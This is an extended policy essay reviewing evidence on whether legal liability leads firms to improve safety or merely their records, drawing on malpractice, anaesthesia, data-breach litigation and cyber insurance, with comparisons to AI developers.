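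Ford eventually made the Pinto safer. It changed the 1977 model to meet a new federal standard on fuel leaks, and in 1978 it recalled about 1.5 million older cars to protect their fuel tanks. The recall came four months after the Grimshaw verdict, but it also followed a federal investigation and much bad publicity, so lawsuits were probably one of several causes.

### When companies changed the design

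Liability seems most likely to change a design when someone can point to a better one. Competitors already made a safer tyre than the one in the Martinez case, and Ford's engineers knew of cheap ways to protect a fuel tank. A plaintiff suing over a chatbot could compare it with a rival's model or with the company's next version. But nobody may know how to remove a subtler fault, such as a tendency to deceive users in rare situations. The developer could then argue truthfully that no safer design existed, and a court might demand only a warning. Products liability could therefore spread proven alignment techniques while doing little to fund the discovery of new ones. The higher research spending that Viscusi and Moore found is a reason to be less pessimistic, although they didn't separate safety research from other research.

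For liability to make a product safer, the manufacturer also has to be able to change it. A company can't redesign an aircraft it sold 20 years ago, but it can retrain a chatbot on its own servers and replace the old version for every user. Once it publishes a model's weights, it is closer to the aircraft maker's position. Liability for published models would do little to make them safer, though it might make the company more careful before publishing the next ones.

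A company may leave a risky market even if it could improve its product. An AI developer afraid of ruinous claims might stop selling to hospitals, as some polymer suppliers stopped selling to implant makers. This would reduce the developer's tort exposure without changing the model, and patients would be safer only if the hospitals replaced the model with something better.

Victims need enough information to sue. Galasso and Luo found that public information about injuries and malfunctions substantially affected the likelihood of litigation over medical devices. AI companies that report incidents only in confidence to a regulator would face less pressure from lawsuits to change their designs.

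## Medical malpractice: safer care, extra tests or better charts?

Medicine is a hard test for tort liability because courts often have to rely on the doctor's own notes, which gives doctors a reason to improve the notes instead of the care. The effects of liability are also unusually easy to study in medicine, because American states have changed their malpractice laws many times since the 1970s and one large group of patients can't sue at all. Economists can therefore compare how doctors behave when the threat of a lawsuit is stronger or weaker.

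### Extra tests, avoided patients and longer notes

Defensive medicine is care that doctors give or withhold mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits. *The Ecology of Defensive Medicine and Malpractice Litigation* distinguishes two forms. In positive defensive medicine, a doctor orders extra tests or procedures, such as a brain scan for an ordinary headache. In negative defensive medicine, a doctor refuses to perform a high-risk procedure, so the patient may have to find another doctor or go without.

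In defensive charting, the doctor gives the same care but writes more about it, for example by listing every side effect she mentioned. An extra scan can help the patient by finding a tumour, or do harm by turning up a harmless shadow that leads to needless surgery. A longer note changes nothing for the patient unless another doctor acts on it. So only defensive charting is defensive documentation in the strict sense. An extra test may be low-value safety work that also happens to leave a reassuring record.

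Most doctors say they practise defensively. *Defensive Medicine in Israel* cites a survey in which 93% of high-risk specialists in Pennsylvania reported doing so. In a national survey of American neurosurgeons, *Malpractice Liability and Defensive Medicine*, 72% said they ordered scans solely for defensive purposes, and 66% said they consulted other doctors for that reason alone. The paper also gives an example of the escalation Parchomovsky and Stein described. Doctors once used a patient's history and a physical examination to decide who needed a scan for back pain, but scans are becoming a routine first step.

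Surveys of doctors are weak evidence of how much liability changes care, since doctors who resent lawsuits have a reason to blame them. According to a review by Katz (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, doctors overestimate both their own risk of a lawsuit and the cost of defensive practice, which probably accounts for about 2.8% of American health spending. Records of what doctors did are more informative. *Association of physician malpractice claims rates with admissions for low-risk chest pain* found that emergency departments admitted more of these patients in states and years with more malpractice claims. But states with many claims may differ in other ways, and the admissions might have helped some patients. A better test would compare similar patients who differ in whether they can sue.

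### What happens when patients can't sue

The US Military Health System provides such a test. Under a doctrine from a 1950 Supreme Court ruling, active-duty service members can't sue over negligent care at a military hospital, but their family members can. Anyone in the system can sue over negligent care at a civilian hospital.

| | Military hospital | Civilian hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Active-duty patient | Can't sue | Can sue |
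| Family member or retiree | Can sue | Can sue |

*Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) uses these rules to estimate what doctors do without liability. It compares the cost of treating active-duty patients in military and civilian hospitals. Military hospitals may be cheaper for unrelated reasons, so it subtracts the same gap for family members, who can sue in both places. Suppose, with invented numbers, that treating an active-duty patient costs $9,000 in a military hospital and $10,000 in a civilian one, while treating a family member costs $9,500 and $10,000. The $500 gap for family members reflects the hospital, and the other $500 of the active-duty gap, 5% of the civilian cost, is the estimated effect of immunity.

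Patients may also choose their hospital partly according to how ill they are. To address this, Frakes and Gruber used the closure of military hospitals between 2003 and 2013, which pushed patients into civilian care whether or not they wanted it. The online appendix lists 15 closures. For patients living within 40 miles of a military hospital, a closure cut the chance of treatment at any military hospital by 23%. After a closure, the intensity of active-duty patients' treatment rose by about 3% to 4% relative to that of other patients. The main results held when Frakes and Gruber left out each closed hospital in turn.

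Overall, immunity lowered inpatient spending by about 5%. NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), a summary of the study, reports a much larger drop in diagnostic testing, which was 22% lower for patients who couldn't sue. Frakes and Gruber found no measurable sign of harm in death rates, unplanned readmissions or patient-safety incidents.

This is the best available evidence that liability leads doctors to order extra tests, but it is less conclusive about whether those tests were worthless. Only 0.47% of the patients died within 90 days, so a 10% rise in deaths would mean about one more death for every 2,000 patients, and the data could miss an increase that small. The outcomes also exclude some benefits of testing, such as an earlier diagnosis that spares a patient months of pain. NBER describes the results on outcomes as "not dispositive" and adds that service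 members are healthier than most people and that military doctors are more likely to earn a salary. Doctors who are paid for each test might order even more of them if they feared a lawsuit.

The 5% could also be too low, because the same doctor may treat both soldiers and their spouses, and she probably doesn't change all her habits between patients. If fear of a lawsuit from a spouse also affects how she treats soldiers, the comparison understates the effect of liability.

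Congress has since let service members claim compensation from the military without going to court. The new process came too late to affect the study and may not have changed doctors' incentives much. *The Feres Doctrine*, from the Pacific Legal Foundation, which opposes the ban on lawsuits, counts 597 malpractice claims between 2020 and 2024, of which the military approved 20.

### Why liability reduces some operations

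The result for childbirth was the opposite. *Defensive Medicine and Obstetric Practices* (Frakes and Gruber, 2020) applied the same method to births in military families and found that immunity increased caesarean sections and the intensity of treatment, again with no measurable harm. MIT News' *Moving beyond “defensive medicine”* puts the increase in caesareans at about 4%, based on data from just over a million births.

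Gruber's explanation is that doctors fear blame for what they do as well as for what they fail to do. A caesarean is major surgery, and a surgeon who injures a mother during an unnecessary one is hard to defend in court. American doctors also usually earn more from a caesarean than from a vaginal birth, so Gruber suggests that fear of lawsuits may offset a financial incentive to operate. The financial explanation fits civilian doctors better than salaried military ones, although a caesarean can save time for either.

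The smaller number of operations could be negative defensive medicine or better care, depending on which mothers went without one. *State medical malpractice laws and utilization of surgical treatment* raises the same problem in orthopaedics. It found that surgery for torn shoulder tendons and broken upper arms was more common under lower malpractice pressure. Under higher pressure, surgeons may have been avoiding risky patients whom they could have helped, or sparing them operations of doubtful value. Deciding between these explanations takes evidence on how the patients fared as well as the number of operations.

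The military comparison has another weakness for childbirth. Frakes, Gruber and Justicz (2023), in *Public and Private Options in Practice*, found that mothers who gave birth off base had notably better outcomes and slightly more intensive care. Immunity can't explain most of that gap, because family members could sue in both places. The gap shows that military and civilian maternity care differ in quality, which makes a small effect of liability harder to detect.

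### Evidence that liability prevents injuries

Currie and MacLeod's *First Do No Harm?* (2006, revised 2008) uses a 10% sample of American birth records from 1989 to 2001 in states that had changed their tort laws. Some had capped damages for pain and suffering, which reduces what a careless doctor can expect to pay. Others had changed joint and several liability, which let a patient recover the full damages from a rich defendant, usually the hospital, even if someone else was mostly to blame. After that reform, a patient could generally collect the full sum only from a defendant that was at least half responsible.

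Damage caps and limits on joint liability are both called "tort reform", and lobbyists often campaign for them together. Currie and MacLeod predicted that they would have opposite effects. A cap reduces what a careless doctor may have to pay in damages. Limiting joint liability makes it harder for a careless doctor to leave the hospital to pay them, so each defendant's liability depends more on its own conduct.

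As predicted, caps on pain-and-suffering damages raised preventable complications of labour by 6% and caesareans by about 5%, while limits on joint liability lowered those complications by 13% and caesareans by about 7%. Neither reform affected complications that a doctor can't do much about, such as a baby in the breech position, so it is less likely that an unrelated change in mothers' health produced the pattern. But neither reform affected newborns' Apgar scores, which rate a baby's condition just after birth.

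Currie and MacLeod found that doctors changed their behaviour before caps ended but not before they began, which is further evidence that the laws were responsible. A new cap applies only to later injuries, so doctors gain nothing by taking less care before it takes effect. When a court strikes down a cap, patients injured while it was in force may benefit, so doctors who expect the ruling have a reason to take more care in advance.

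The estimate for caps is less reliable than the one for joint liability reform. States often adopted the two reforms together, and the estimate for caps depended on including both in the same analysis.

Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The deterrent effect of tort law*, reported a similar effect across hospital care. After states capped pain-and-suffering damages, preventable adverse events, such as catheter infections and instruments left inside patients, became more common. An earlier version of the study compared five states that adopted caps in the mid-2000s with others that didn't. Relias Media, which publishes news for hospital managers, notes that injuries rose in Black's research but deaths did not. If hospitals had responded to lawsuits only with tests and paperwork, a cap should have left the injury rate unchanged.

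### Why the studies disagree

A 2020 review by Michelle Mello, Michael Frakes and two colleagues in the medical journal *JAMA* reached a much less favourable conclusion. Most of the 37 studies it covered found no association between greater liability risk and better care. Of 20 studies of deaths outside obstetrics, 15 found no association and 5 found limited evidence of one. None of the seven studies of readmissions and avoidable hospital stays found an association. Results were more mixed in obstetrics, where 7 of 16 studies found some evidence of an association, and for other measures of quality such as patient-safety events, where 5 of 12 did.

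Counting studies this way gives a small, imprecise study the same weight as a large one, and a study that finds no effect may have been unable to detect one. The results still show an informative pattern, with evidence for deterrence more common where researchers measured specific injuries than where they measured deaths. Most hospital deaths have nothing to do with negligence, so even a large fall in negligent injuries would barely change the death rate. Zabinski and Black's study, which appeared after the review, fits this pattern.

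The estimated effect of tort reform also depends on which reforms are studied. If Currie and MacLeod are right, researchers who combine damage caps and limits on joint liability in one measure of "tort reform" may find no effect because the two reforms offset each other. *Association Between US Physician Malpractice Claims Rates and Hospital Admission Rates* also notes that the estimated effect of liability on doctors varies in size and even direction with the measure of legal risk.

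Insurance explains why many of the effects are small. Doctors rarely pay damages themselves, because claims seldom exceed their coverage. As Currie and MacLeod explain, insurers generally base a doctor's premium on specialty and area rather than her own record, so a careful obstetrician pays about as much as a careless one nearby. The remaining pressure comes from things insurance doesn't cover, namely the time and distress of a lawsuit and the entry in a national database that hospitals can search before hiring. A cap on damages reduces this pressure only indirectly, by making some cases worth too little for a lawyer to take.

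The studies of caps also disagree less than they seem to. *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?* (Frakes and Jena, 2014) covers a longer period, 1979 to 2005, including the 1980s, when most states adopted caps. It found no significant effect on preventable complications of childbirth. But its margin of error allowed for an increase of up to 6.9%, which includes Currie and MacLeod's estimate of 6%. Both studies could be right if caps do modest harm. Neither supports the claim that ordinary changes in malpractice damages greatly affect how safe care is.

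### What changed when courts raised the standard

Frakes and Jena think most of this research addresses the wrong question, because economists write about liability "pressure" without asking "pressure to do what?" In malpractice cases, courts usually judge a doctor by what other doctors customarily do. If most doctors in a field neglect a useful precaution, a doctor who neglects it too is unlikely to be found negligent. Higher damages therefore can't push doctors to do more than is customary, except by frightening those who are unsure what a court will consider customary.

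Changes to the standard of care are therefore a better test. American courts once compared a doctor with others in the same area. Starting in the 1960s, most states replaced this locality rule with a national standard. Because treatment varied greatly between regions, the new rule called for more of certain treatments in some states and less in others, without changing the damages.

Frakes (2013) found that after a state adopted the national rule, the gap between state and national rates of various heart and childbirth procedures shrank by 30% to 50%. This is strong evidence that doctors follow the standard that courts apply. However, Frakes found no accompanying change in patients' health, so practice may have become more uniform without improving care.

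Frakes and Jena then looked directly at the quality of care. About 14 states adopted the national standard during the study period. The new rule required better care in states that began with worse results than the national average, and arguably permitted worse care in states that began with better results. The table shows the changes in their simplest comparisons, where a minus sign means fewer bad outcomes.

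| Bad outcome | After a damage cap | After the standard rose | After the standard fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital deaths from selected conditions | +0.8% | −7.6% | +5.2% |
| Avoidable hospital admissions | +0.3% | −47.4% | −1.4% |
| Severe tears in childbirth | −2.2% | −12.6% | −4.3% |
| Preventable childbirth complications | −1.2% | −40.3% | +11% |

Avoidable admissions are those that good care outside hospital would have prevented, such as for a crisis caused by uncontrolled diabetes. The 47% fall in these admissions is suspiciously large for a change in a legal rule, and it shrank to 22% once Frakes and Jena adjusted for other differences between states and for existing trends. The same adjustments barely changed the reduction in deaths, which was 8% to 9%.

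States with unusually bad results tend to drift back towards the average, which could have produced some of this improvement without any change in the law. Frakes and Jena checked for such a trend before the reforms and didn't find one. Drift would also have made the best states clearly worse, but on most measures they didn't get much worse. The estimates still depend on a few states, so it would be a mistake to give a precise figure.

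Fear of lawsuits may not be the only reason care improved. Doctors also learn from a change in the legal standard that colleagues elsewhere practice differently, and some may switch because they now believe the other method is better. Under either explanation, a clear demand improved care more than a change in the amount of damages did. This supports the substitution argument's prediction that what courts examine matters more than how much they award. It also weakens the argument's pessimistic conclusion, because the doctors changed their care and not just their notes.

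### How anaesthesia became safer

Supporters of liability often point to anaesthesia, where the profession studied lawsuits to find out what was going wrong. In the early 1980s anaesthetists were among the most expensive doctors to insure. In 1982 the television programme *20/20* reported that thousands of patients a year would die or suffer brain damage from anaesthetic accidents. Ellison Pierce, who soon became president of the American Society of Anesthesiologists, made safety the society's priority.

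In the mid-1980s the society began its Closed Claims Project. Malpractice insurers opened their files on finished cases, and anaesthetists recorded on a standard form how each injury had happened. A single hospital might see one such disaster in several years, so its staff could easily blame bad luck. With hundreds of files together, the anaesthetists could see that the same few accidents kept recurring. Robert Caplan and colleagues published an analysis of 1,541 claims in 1990. Breathing problems had caused 34% of the injuries, and 85% of these cases ended in death or brain damage. Often the patient wasn't getting enough air, or the breathing tube had gone into the oesophagus instead of the windpipe, and nobody had noticed in time.

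Harvard's teaching hospitals had already adopted minimum standards for monitoring patients under anaesthesia in 1985. Their shared insurer was paying out heavily for anaesthetic injuries, and a committee that reviewed the accidents wrote the standards. An anaesthetist had to stay in the room throughout, check blood pressure and heart rate at least every five minutes, and continuously monitor breathing and circulation. The national society adopted similar standards in 1986 and later required pulse oximeters, which clip on a finger and measure oxygen in the blood.

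Deaths from anaesthesia then fell, by the usual account, from about 1 in 5,000 patients to 1 in 200,000 or fewer. The Institute of Medicine repeated this claim in its 1999 report *To Err Is Human*. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2005 that anaesthetists were also paying less for malpractice insurance, after inflation, than they had 20 years earlier.

Both parts of this story need qualifying. Robert Lagasse, an anaesthetist who reviewed published anaesthesia death rates in 2002, put the rate at about 1 in 13,000 and questioned whether the improvement had been so dramatic. The lowest rates came from fairly healthy patients, while the older, higher rates included patients who were already very ill.

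The effect of the monitoring standards is uncertain too. John Eichhorn, who had helped write Harvard's, counted serious accidents among relatively healthy patients in its hospitals and found ten among roughly 757,000 patients before the standards and one among 244,000 afterwards. At the old rate, the second group would have had about three, so the fall could be partly chance. In a 1993 randomised trial of more than 20,000 Danish patients, pulse oximeters helped staff notice low oxygen but didn't significantly reduce complications or deaths. Such deaths are so rare that even this trial was too small to rule out a worthwhile benefit. In 2006 Frederick Cheney and colleagues reported that the share of closed claims involving death or brain damage had been falling since 1975, and that the spread of the new monitors didn't seem to explain the fall.

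Liability probably deserves some of the credit for safer anaesthesia, but not all of it. David Hyman and Charles Silver argued in 2005 that malpractice claims gave anaesthetists a motive to improve, through their premiums, and the information they needed to do it. The Harvard committee is good evidence for this, since an insurer's losses prompted its work. But television publicity and a determined leader also mattered, and engineers were developing better monitors anyway. Obstetricians and neurosurgeons paid very high premiums in the same years without a comparable change.

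The difference may be due to the type of accident. An anaesthetist could often prevent a disaster by noticing a misplaced tube a few minutes earlier, and a machine could help with that. Lawsuits probably sped up the adoption of precautions that were already feasible. The information they produced may also have done more good than the threat of being sued, which might have led mainly to longer anaesthetic records if the files had not been shared.

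### Do lawyers or bills make doctors write so much?

Christine Sinsky and colleagues observed 57 American doctors for 430 hours in a study published in 2016. The doctors spent 27% of their office day with patients and 49% on electronic records and desk work. American doctors have to document a visit to be paid for it, so the time they spend on records can't all be attributed to malpractice liability.

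International comparisons can't separate the effects of malpractice suits from those of billing. In 2021, A Jay Holmgren and colleagues compared clinicians who used the same company's record software in the United States and in other countries. The Americans spent 90 minutes a day actively using it, and the others spent 59. More of the text in American notes came from templates and copying, which can make it harder for the next doctor to find what they need. Other rich countries tend to have both fewer malpractice suits and simpler billing, so either could account for the difference.

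In a 2019 national survey of office-based doctors, about 85% agreed that documentation done only for billing added to the time they spent on records. In January 2021, new rules allowed doctors to bill for an office visit according to its length or the difficulty of their decisions, so they no longer had to justify the charge with a detailed account of the patient's history and examination. Nate Apathy and colleagues examined records from more than 300,000 clinicians and found no meaningful fall in the length of notes or the time spent writing them after the change.

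That result is consistent with fear of lawsuits, because the legal reasons for writing a long note hadn't changed. It is also consistent with habit, old templates and hospital managers who hadn't updated their requirements. To measure defensive charting, researchers would have to compare notes written under different liability but the same billing rules. The military hospitals could provide that comparison. If doctors there write shorter notes about soldiers, who can't sue, than about soldiers' families with the same illness, liability is a likely cause. Frakes and Gruber measured treatment and not the length of notes, so the case against liability has much weaker evidence on charting than on extra tests.

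### From one patient at a time to one model for millions

An AI company that retrains a chatbot pays once for a change that reaches every user, whereas a doctor has to take care with each new patient, and every extra scan costs money. In a made-up example, a $2 million repair to a model with 20 million users costs 10 cents per user. A lasting improvement is therefore often much better value for an AI company than for a doctor, although the company can also add a disclaimer to every answer for almost nothing.

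Defensive habits spread just as easily. A chatbot that sends every user with a headache to an emergency department is the nearest equivalent of positive defensive medicine, and one that refuses to discuss headaches is the equivalent of negative defensive medicine. A doctor who turns away a risky patient affects one person, who can try another doctor, but a single change in a chatbot's training could withdraw useful advice from millions of people. Few of them would know what they had missed, and they would have little basis for a lawsuit. Any measure of whether liability has made a chatbot safer should therefore count the harm from refusals as well as from bad answers.

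AI companies also lack two protections that weaken doctors' incentives. A doctor's insurer pays nearly all the damages and barely adjusts her premium, while a large AI company may bear much of the cost itself, depending on its insurance. Courts also defer to customary practice much more in malpractice cases than in ordinary negligence cases, where they can find a whole industry careless, as with the tugboat that had no radio. For both reasons, studies of doctors may understate how strongly an AI company would respond to liability.

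The national standard worked by making some doctors do what others already did. Courts could similarly press a lab to run a safety test that its competitors run. But there are only a few leading developers, so a custom that all of them find convenient could take hold quickly.

An AI company could copy the anaesthetists' method with better data. Closed claims cover only patients who were hurt and sued, so they can't show how often accidents happen. A company's logs also include the conversations that went well, and its engineers can compare two versions of a model on similar users, which a hospital can't do with its anaesthetists. But the anaesthetists studied closed cases, so their conclusions could no longer hurt the defendants. A company that searches its current logs for dangerous answers is producing evidence that could be used against it in future lawsuits.

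## Data-breach lawsuits and cyber insurance: security work or legal protection?

When hackers steal customers' records, the company needs to find out how they got in, but anything it writes down may help those customers sue. An AI developer has much the same problem when it investigates why its chatbot gave a dangerous answer. In both cases the technology changes quickly and outsiders can rarely see what went wrong. Companies that hold personal data have faced lawsuits and bought insurance against them for about 20 years, so researchers can already observe how they respond.

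### Who gets sued after a breach

In *Empirical Analysis of Data Breach Litigation* (2014), Romanosky, Hoffman and Acquisti used the dockets of more than 230 federal cases from 2000 to 2010 to study which breaches lead to lawsuits. The odds of a lawsuit were 3.5 times higher if people had lost money and about six times lower if the company had offered free credit monitoring, which warns people when someone borrows in their name. Defendants settled 30% more often when plaintiffs alleged a financial loss or when a court had let them sue together as a class.

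Credit monitoring is a modest form of safety work because it can limit the damage from a theft, but it does nothing to keep the next intruder out. If it deters lawsuits as well as these odds suggest, it reduces tort exposure far more cheaply than rebuilding a network. The odds may overstate its effect, though, because companies that offer monitoring may also treat their customers better in other ways.

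The law firm Duane Morris counted roughly 600 data-breach class actions in 2022 and nearly 1,500 in 2024. But few cyber incidents lead to litigation, and many of those cases settle before discovery, according to *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023). Plaintiffs in federal court have to show a concrete injury, which is difficult if nobody has misused their data yet. A ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment, may not expose any customer data.

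Some settlements require companies to spend money on security. After its 2017 breach, the credit bureau Equifax agreed to spend at least $1 billion on data security over five years. T-Mobile agreed in 2022 to pay customers $350 million and spend another $150 million on security by the end of 2023. These are the clearest cases of breach lawsuits leading to security work, but both companies might have spent much of the money anyway, and regulators were also pursuing Equifax. Nor does such spending guarantee safety. Within months of its settlement, and before the spending deadline, T-Mobile lost data on about 37 million accounts to another intruder.

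### How lawyers run the investigation

*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) examines what happens inside a company after a breach, using 69 interviews from 2020 to 2022 with lawyers, technical investigators, insurers, regulators and others. *Lessons Lost* appears to use the same interviews, so the two papers are best treated as one body of evidence.

After a breach, a company with cyber insurance often starts by calling its insurer's emergency number, and a law firm that the insurer has approved usually answers. Lawyers coordinated the response to more than 4,000 incidents in 2018. The security company CrowdStrike reported that outside lawyers directed 49% of its investigations in 2020.

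The lawyer then hires the technical investigators, normally under a three-way contract stating that their work will help the lawyer give legal advice. This wording is meant to make the investigation privileged. Some lawyers also insist on investigators who have never worked for the client, because a court may decide that an existing supplier was just doing its usual job. These new investigators have to learn the client's network while the attacker may still be inside it.

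During the investigation, the lawyer joins any conversation that might reveal a mistake by the client. Technical staff can usually ask each other for log files without the lawyer, but they can't discuss how someone configured the firewall. Many lawyers share the main findings only with a small group of decision-makers. The employees who know the system best may have to leave a call as soon as they have answered the investigators' questions.

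If the investigators write a report, the lawyers edit it. One lawyer's guidelines were "no adjectives, no adverbs." A former investigator described arguing for two or three days with lawyers who didn't want the report to call a particular server vulnerable. Often there is no report. None of the 23 lawyers in the main group always encouraged one, and about half routinely told investigators not to write one. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because it would have to "document all the screw ups."

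Advice on preventing the next attack worries lawyers even more. Suppose the investigators recommend nine improvements and the company makes three. If another attacker later exploits a weakness that one of the other six was meant to fix, the plaintiffs can show the jury a warning from the company's own expert. Many lawyers therefore prefer investigators to give their recommendations orally.

### Why a useful report is harder to protect

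A 2020 ruling against the bank Capital One made lawyers more cautious. Hackers had stolen data on about 100 million of its customers the year before. The bank's law firm, Debevoise & Plimpton, directed an investigation by the security company Mandiant, whose report explained which defences had failed and how to fix them. When customers sued, a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to hand over the report, because the bank hadn't shown that the report would have been substantially different without the threat of a lawsuit. The court also noted that Mandiant had already been on retainer and that managers and technical staff had received the report.

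The ruling makes sense under privilege law, which isn't supposed to cover ordinary business records. But under the ruling, the features that make a report useful to engineers also make it harder to protect from disclosure. A report is more likely to prevent another breach if it contains recommendations, if its writers know the network well, and if the people who run the network can read it. Each of these is also evidence that the company wanted the report for business reasons.

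One lawyer told the researchers that about 75% of investigations had produced a written report before the Capital One ruling, and that more than 75% did not afterwards. Another found it easier to tell plaintiffs "I'm sorry, we don't have one." Several said they were least likely to request a report if the investigation had found very poor defences, and more likely to request one if the company had been attacked despite good security. Because lawyers avoid creating records in this way, the incidents from which the most could be learned are the least likely to be documented.

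### What the company fails to learn

Spoken advice is easily lost or distorted. An investigator may need to give a company thousands of internet addresses to block, too many to read aloud. Employees who heard the advice may leave before the company finishes the repairs. When a lawyer relays the advice, technical details can change, which interviewees compared to the game of telephone.

The missing report also weakens the people inside the company who want better security. An IT director who asks the board for money has to argue from memory instead of citing an outside expert's written recommendation, and can't use that recommendation a year later to check what remains undone. An AI company could have the same problem if its lawyers directed every investigation of a serious failure and let only a few executives see the findings. The engineers training the next model might then never learn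 why the last one failed.

Other companies also learn less. According to Woods and colleagues, one of the largest American cyber insurers saw an investigator's report in fewer than 5% of claims. Lawyers fear that sharing a report with an insurer will waive privilege, although many think a court would probably accept that the insurer and its customer have a common interest. A regulator admitted asking for reports only half-heartedly, because by then most companies weren't writing them.

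Payment-card breaches are an exception. The card industry's rules require a company that loses card data to let a certified investigator examine the breach and share the findings with the industry's standards council. When hackers stole card data from the retailer Target in 2013, the company ran this required investigation alongside a second one for its lawyers. Target accepted that plaintiffs could obtain the findings of the first, and a court let it withhold those of the second. So lawyers can keep their own analysis private without suppressing the facts, at least when someone can demand those facts.

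Schwarcz and colleagues would extend this to other breaches. They propose protecting the material that investigators produce, whether or not a lawyer hired them, while requiring the company to disclose specific evidence about the attack. Without that disclosure, the protection would make it harder for customers to prove that a company had been careless.

The interviews showed much less effect on work done before a breach. Courts rarely let companies withhold routine security tests, but most interviewees thought the danger that companies would therefore avoid testing was largely theoretical, because preventing an attack is worth far more than keeping an embarrassing document out of court. This counts against the strongest version of the argument that liability makes companies prefer ignorance. However, lawyers sometimes softened alarming test reports, and one told testers to leave a terrible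 report in draft.

### How much the interviews can prove

Interviews are good for discovering a practice that companies hide, but they don't measure its effects well. The researchers approached firms that insurers used often, looked for well-known specialists and followed recommendations from people they had already met. They reached 70% of the law firms that appeared on more than two insurers' lists. People who agreed to talk may still have differed from those who declined, and the study left out companies' in-house lawyers.

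The interviewees also had financial interests at stake. Investigators earn money by writing reports and selling the improvements they recommend, while law firms earn money by controlling investigations. Several lawyers dismissed the recommendations as generic sales pitches, and some may have been. The two groups disagreed about whether spoken advice was enough, and the study didn't measure whether companies given spoken advice made fewer repairs.

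The researchers checked their findings by sending lawyers and other participants a summary for correction. They also presented their account of the insurance market at an online workshop, where practitioners' objections led them to drop one of 12 claims. These checks give good reason to believe that lawyers restrict reports, but they don't show whether those restrictions cause more breaches. Testing that would require comparing repairs and later attacks at similar companies with and without written reports.

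### What companies buy after a breach

Hospitals provide some of the best data on spending, because American law makes them report large breaches. Choi and Johnson (2019) found that a breach was associated with a 64% rise in a hospital's annual advertising spending. The range of uncertainty was about 7% to well over 100%, so the study is better evidence that advertising rose than of how much. The hospitals were probably trying to keep their patients, and advertising doesn't make patient records more secure.

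IT spending is harder to interpret, because a larger budget could pay for better access controls but also for new billing software. Kwon and Johnson (2014) looked specifically at security investments by American healthcare organisations and found that those made before a breach were associated with fewer later failures than those made in response to one. Proactive investments also worked less well when outside requirements had forced them than when the organisation had chosen them. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to improve security through outside pressure, although organisations that invest voluntarily may simply be better run.

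Corey Angst and three co-authors asked in 2017 whether hospitals used the security systems they bought. They combined data on more than 5,000 hospitals with records of 938 breaches between 2005 and 2013. Using a statistical model, they divided the hospitals into "substantive" adopters, which built security into their daily routines, and "symbolic" adopters, which bought the technology mainly to look legitimate. Owning more security technology didn't by itself reduce breaches. The technology worked better at substantive adopters, though even there the benefits took time to appear.

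A hospital that buys monitoring software but assigns no one to read the alerts can point to the purchase in court, but it is little safer from a breach. The study's results are consistent with this pattern, but the researchers didn't observe whether staff read alerts. They inferred symbolic adoption from features such as a hospital's size, age and ownership, and smaller, older hospitals were more likely to be classified as symbolic adopters. Those hospitals may have wanted better security but lacked the staff to run it.

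Security work can also do harm. Choi, Johnson and Lehmann (2019) found that after a breach, patients with suspected heart attacks waited up to 2.7 minutes longer for a heart test, and deaths within 30 days of a heart attack rose by as much as 0.36 percentage points. One explanation is that new login steps slowed down doctors and nurses, though the researchers didn't observe those steps directly. The result is still a reason to measure harm to patients as well as the number of stolen records.

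None of these studies isolates the effect of lawsuits. Even if nobody sues, a breached company has to pay to restore its systems, notify customers and answer regulators, and its managers have just seen how weak their defences were. A study that compares breached hospitals with others measures the combined effect of all this. Some of the improvement may also come from publicity. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) estimated that state laws requiring companies to disclose breaches reduced identity theft by about 6%, but did not separate the effect of better security from that of customers protecting themselves.

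To isolate the effect of liability, researchers would need to compare similar breaches where only some victims could easily sue. In January 2020, California began letting residents claim $100 to $750 each for certain breaches caused by poor security, without proving a financial loss. Researchers could check whether companies with many Californian customers then improved their security more than others. But the pandemic began within weeks and ransomware attacks surged, which would make the comparison hard to interpret.

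### Safe harbours for companies that follow a standard

Several states have tried to encourage better security by offering companies a safe harbour from some liability. Ohio passed the first such law in 2018. Under Ohio's law, a company sued in tort over a breach has a defence if it created, maintained and complied with a written security programme that reasonably conforms to a recognised standard, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology's cybersecurity framework. Utah adopted a similar defence in 2021. Connecticut's 2021 law protects companies only from punitive damages, as does a 2025 Texas law for businesses with fewer than 250 employees.

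These laws partly reverse the incentive to avoid keeping records, since a company can't use the defence without evidence of what it did. How much they improve security depends on how courts interpret "complied." A company has to do the security work if the judge asks whether it installed the updates its programme called for, but defensive documentation is enough if the judge accepts the programme document and a consultant's certificate.

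Tennessee went further in 2024. It protected companies from class actions over breaches unless they had been grossly negligent or worse, and it didn't require them to follow any standard. Comparing it with Ohio could help show whether requiring a standard matters. Security should improve more in Ohio if companies work to earn the protection, but in neither state if the laws only make them less afraid of lawsuits.

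Safe harbours are a plausible idea, but there seems to be no good evidence yet of their effects. Few companies have tested the defences in court, and a national company sued in several states gains little from a defence available in only one. Counting breaches wouldn't show whether safe harbours work, because a company with better monitoring detects more breaches.

### Why insurers reward security so little

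Insurers can encourage care by charging careful customers less, but Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that cyber insurers have largely failed to do this.

Insurers usually assess customers with a long questionnaire, which tends to miss important details. A company may truthfully answer that it uses multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone, while leaving some accounts without it. In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked a court to cancel a policy it had sold to International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. Travelers alleged that the company had claimed to use multi-factor authentication widely but used it only to protect its firewall. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy, so Travelers avoided the claim, but the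 questionnaire hadn't prevented the attack.

Inspecting a company's security more closely would cost insurers more and might drive customers to a less demanding competitor. According to Schwarcz and Wolff, insurers therefore base most premiums on a company's revenue or industry. Suppose a company could spend $50,000 on better access controls that would cut its expected insured losses by $70,000 a year. If its premium depends only on revenue, the insurer keeps the $70,000. The company gains only from avoiding losses that the policy doesn't cover, such as the deductible and lost customers, and may decide the controls aren't worth buying.

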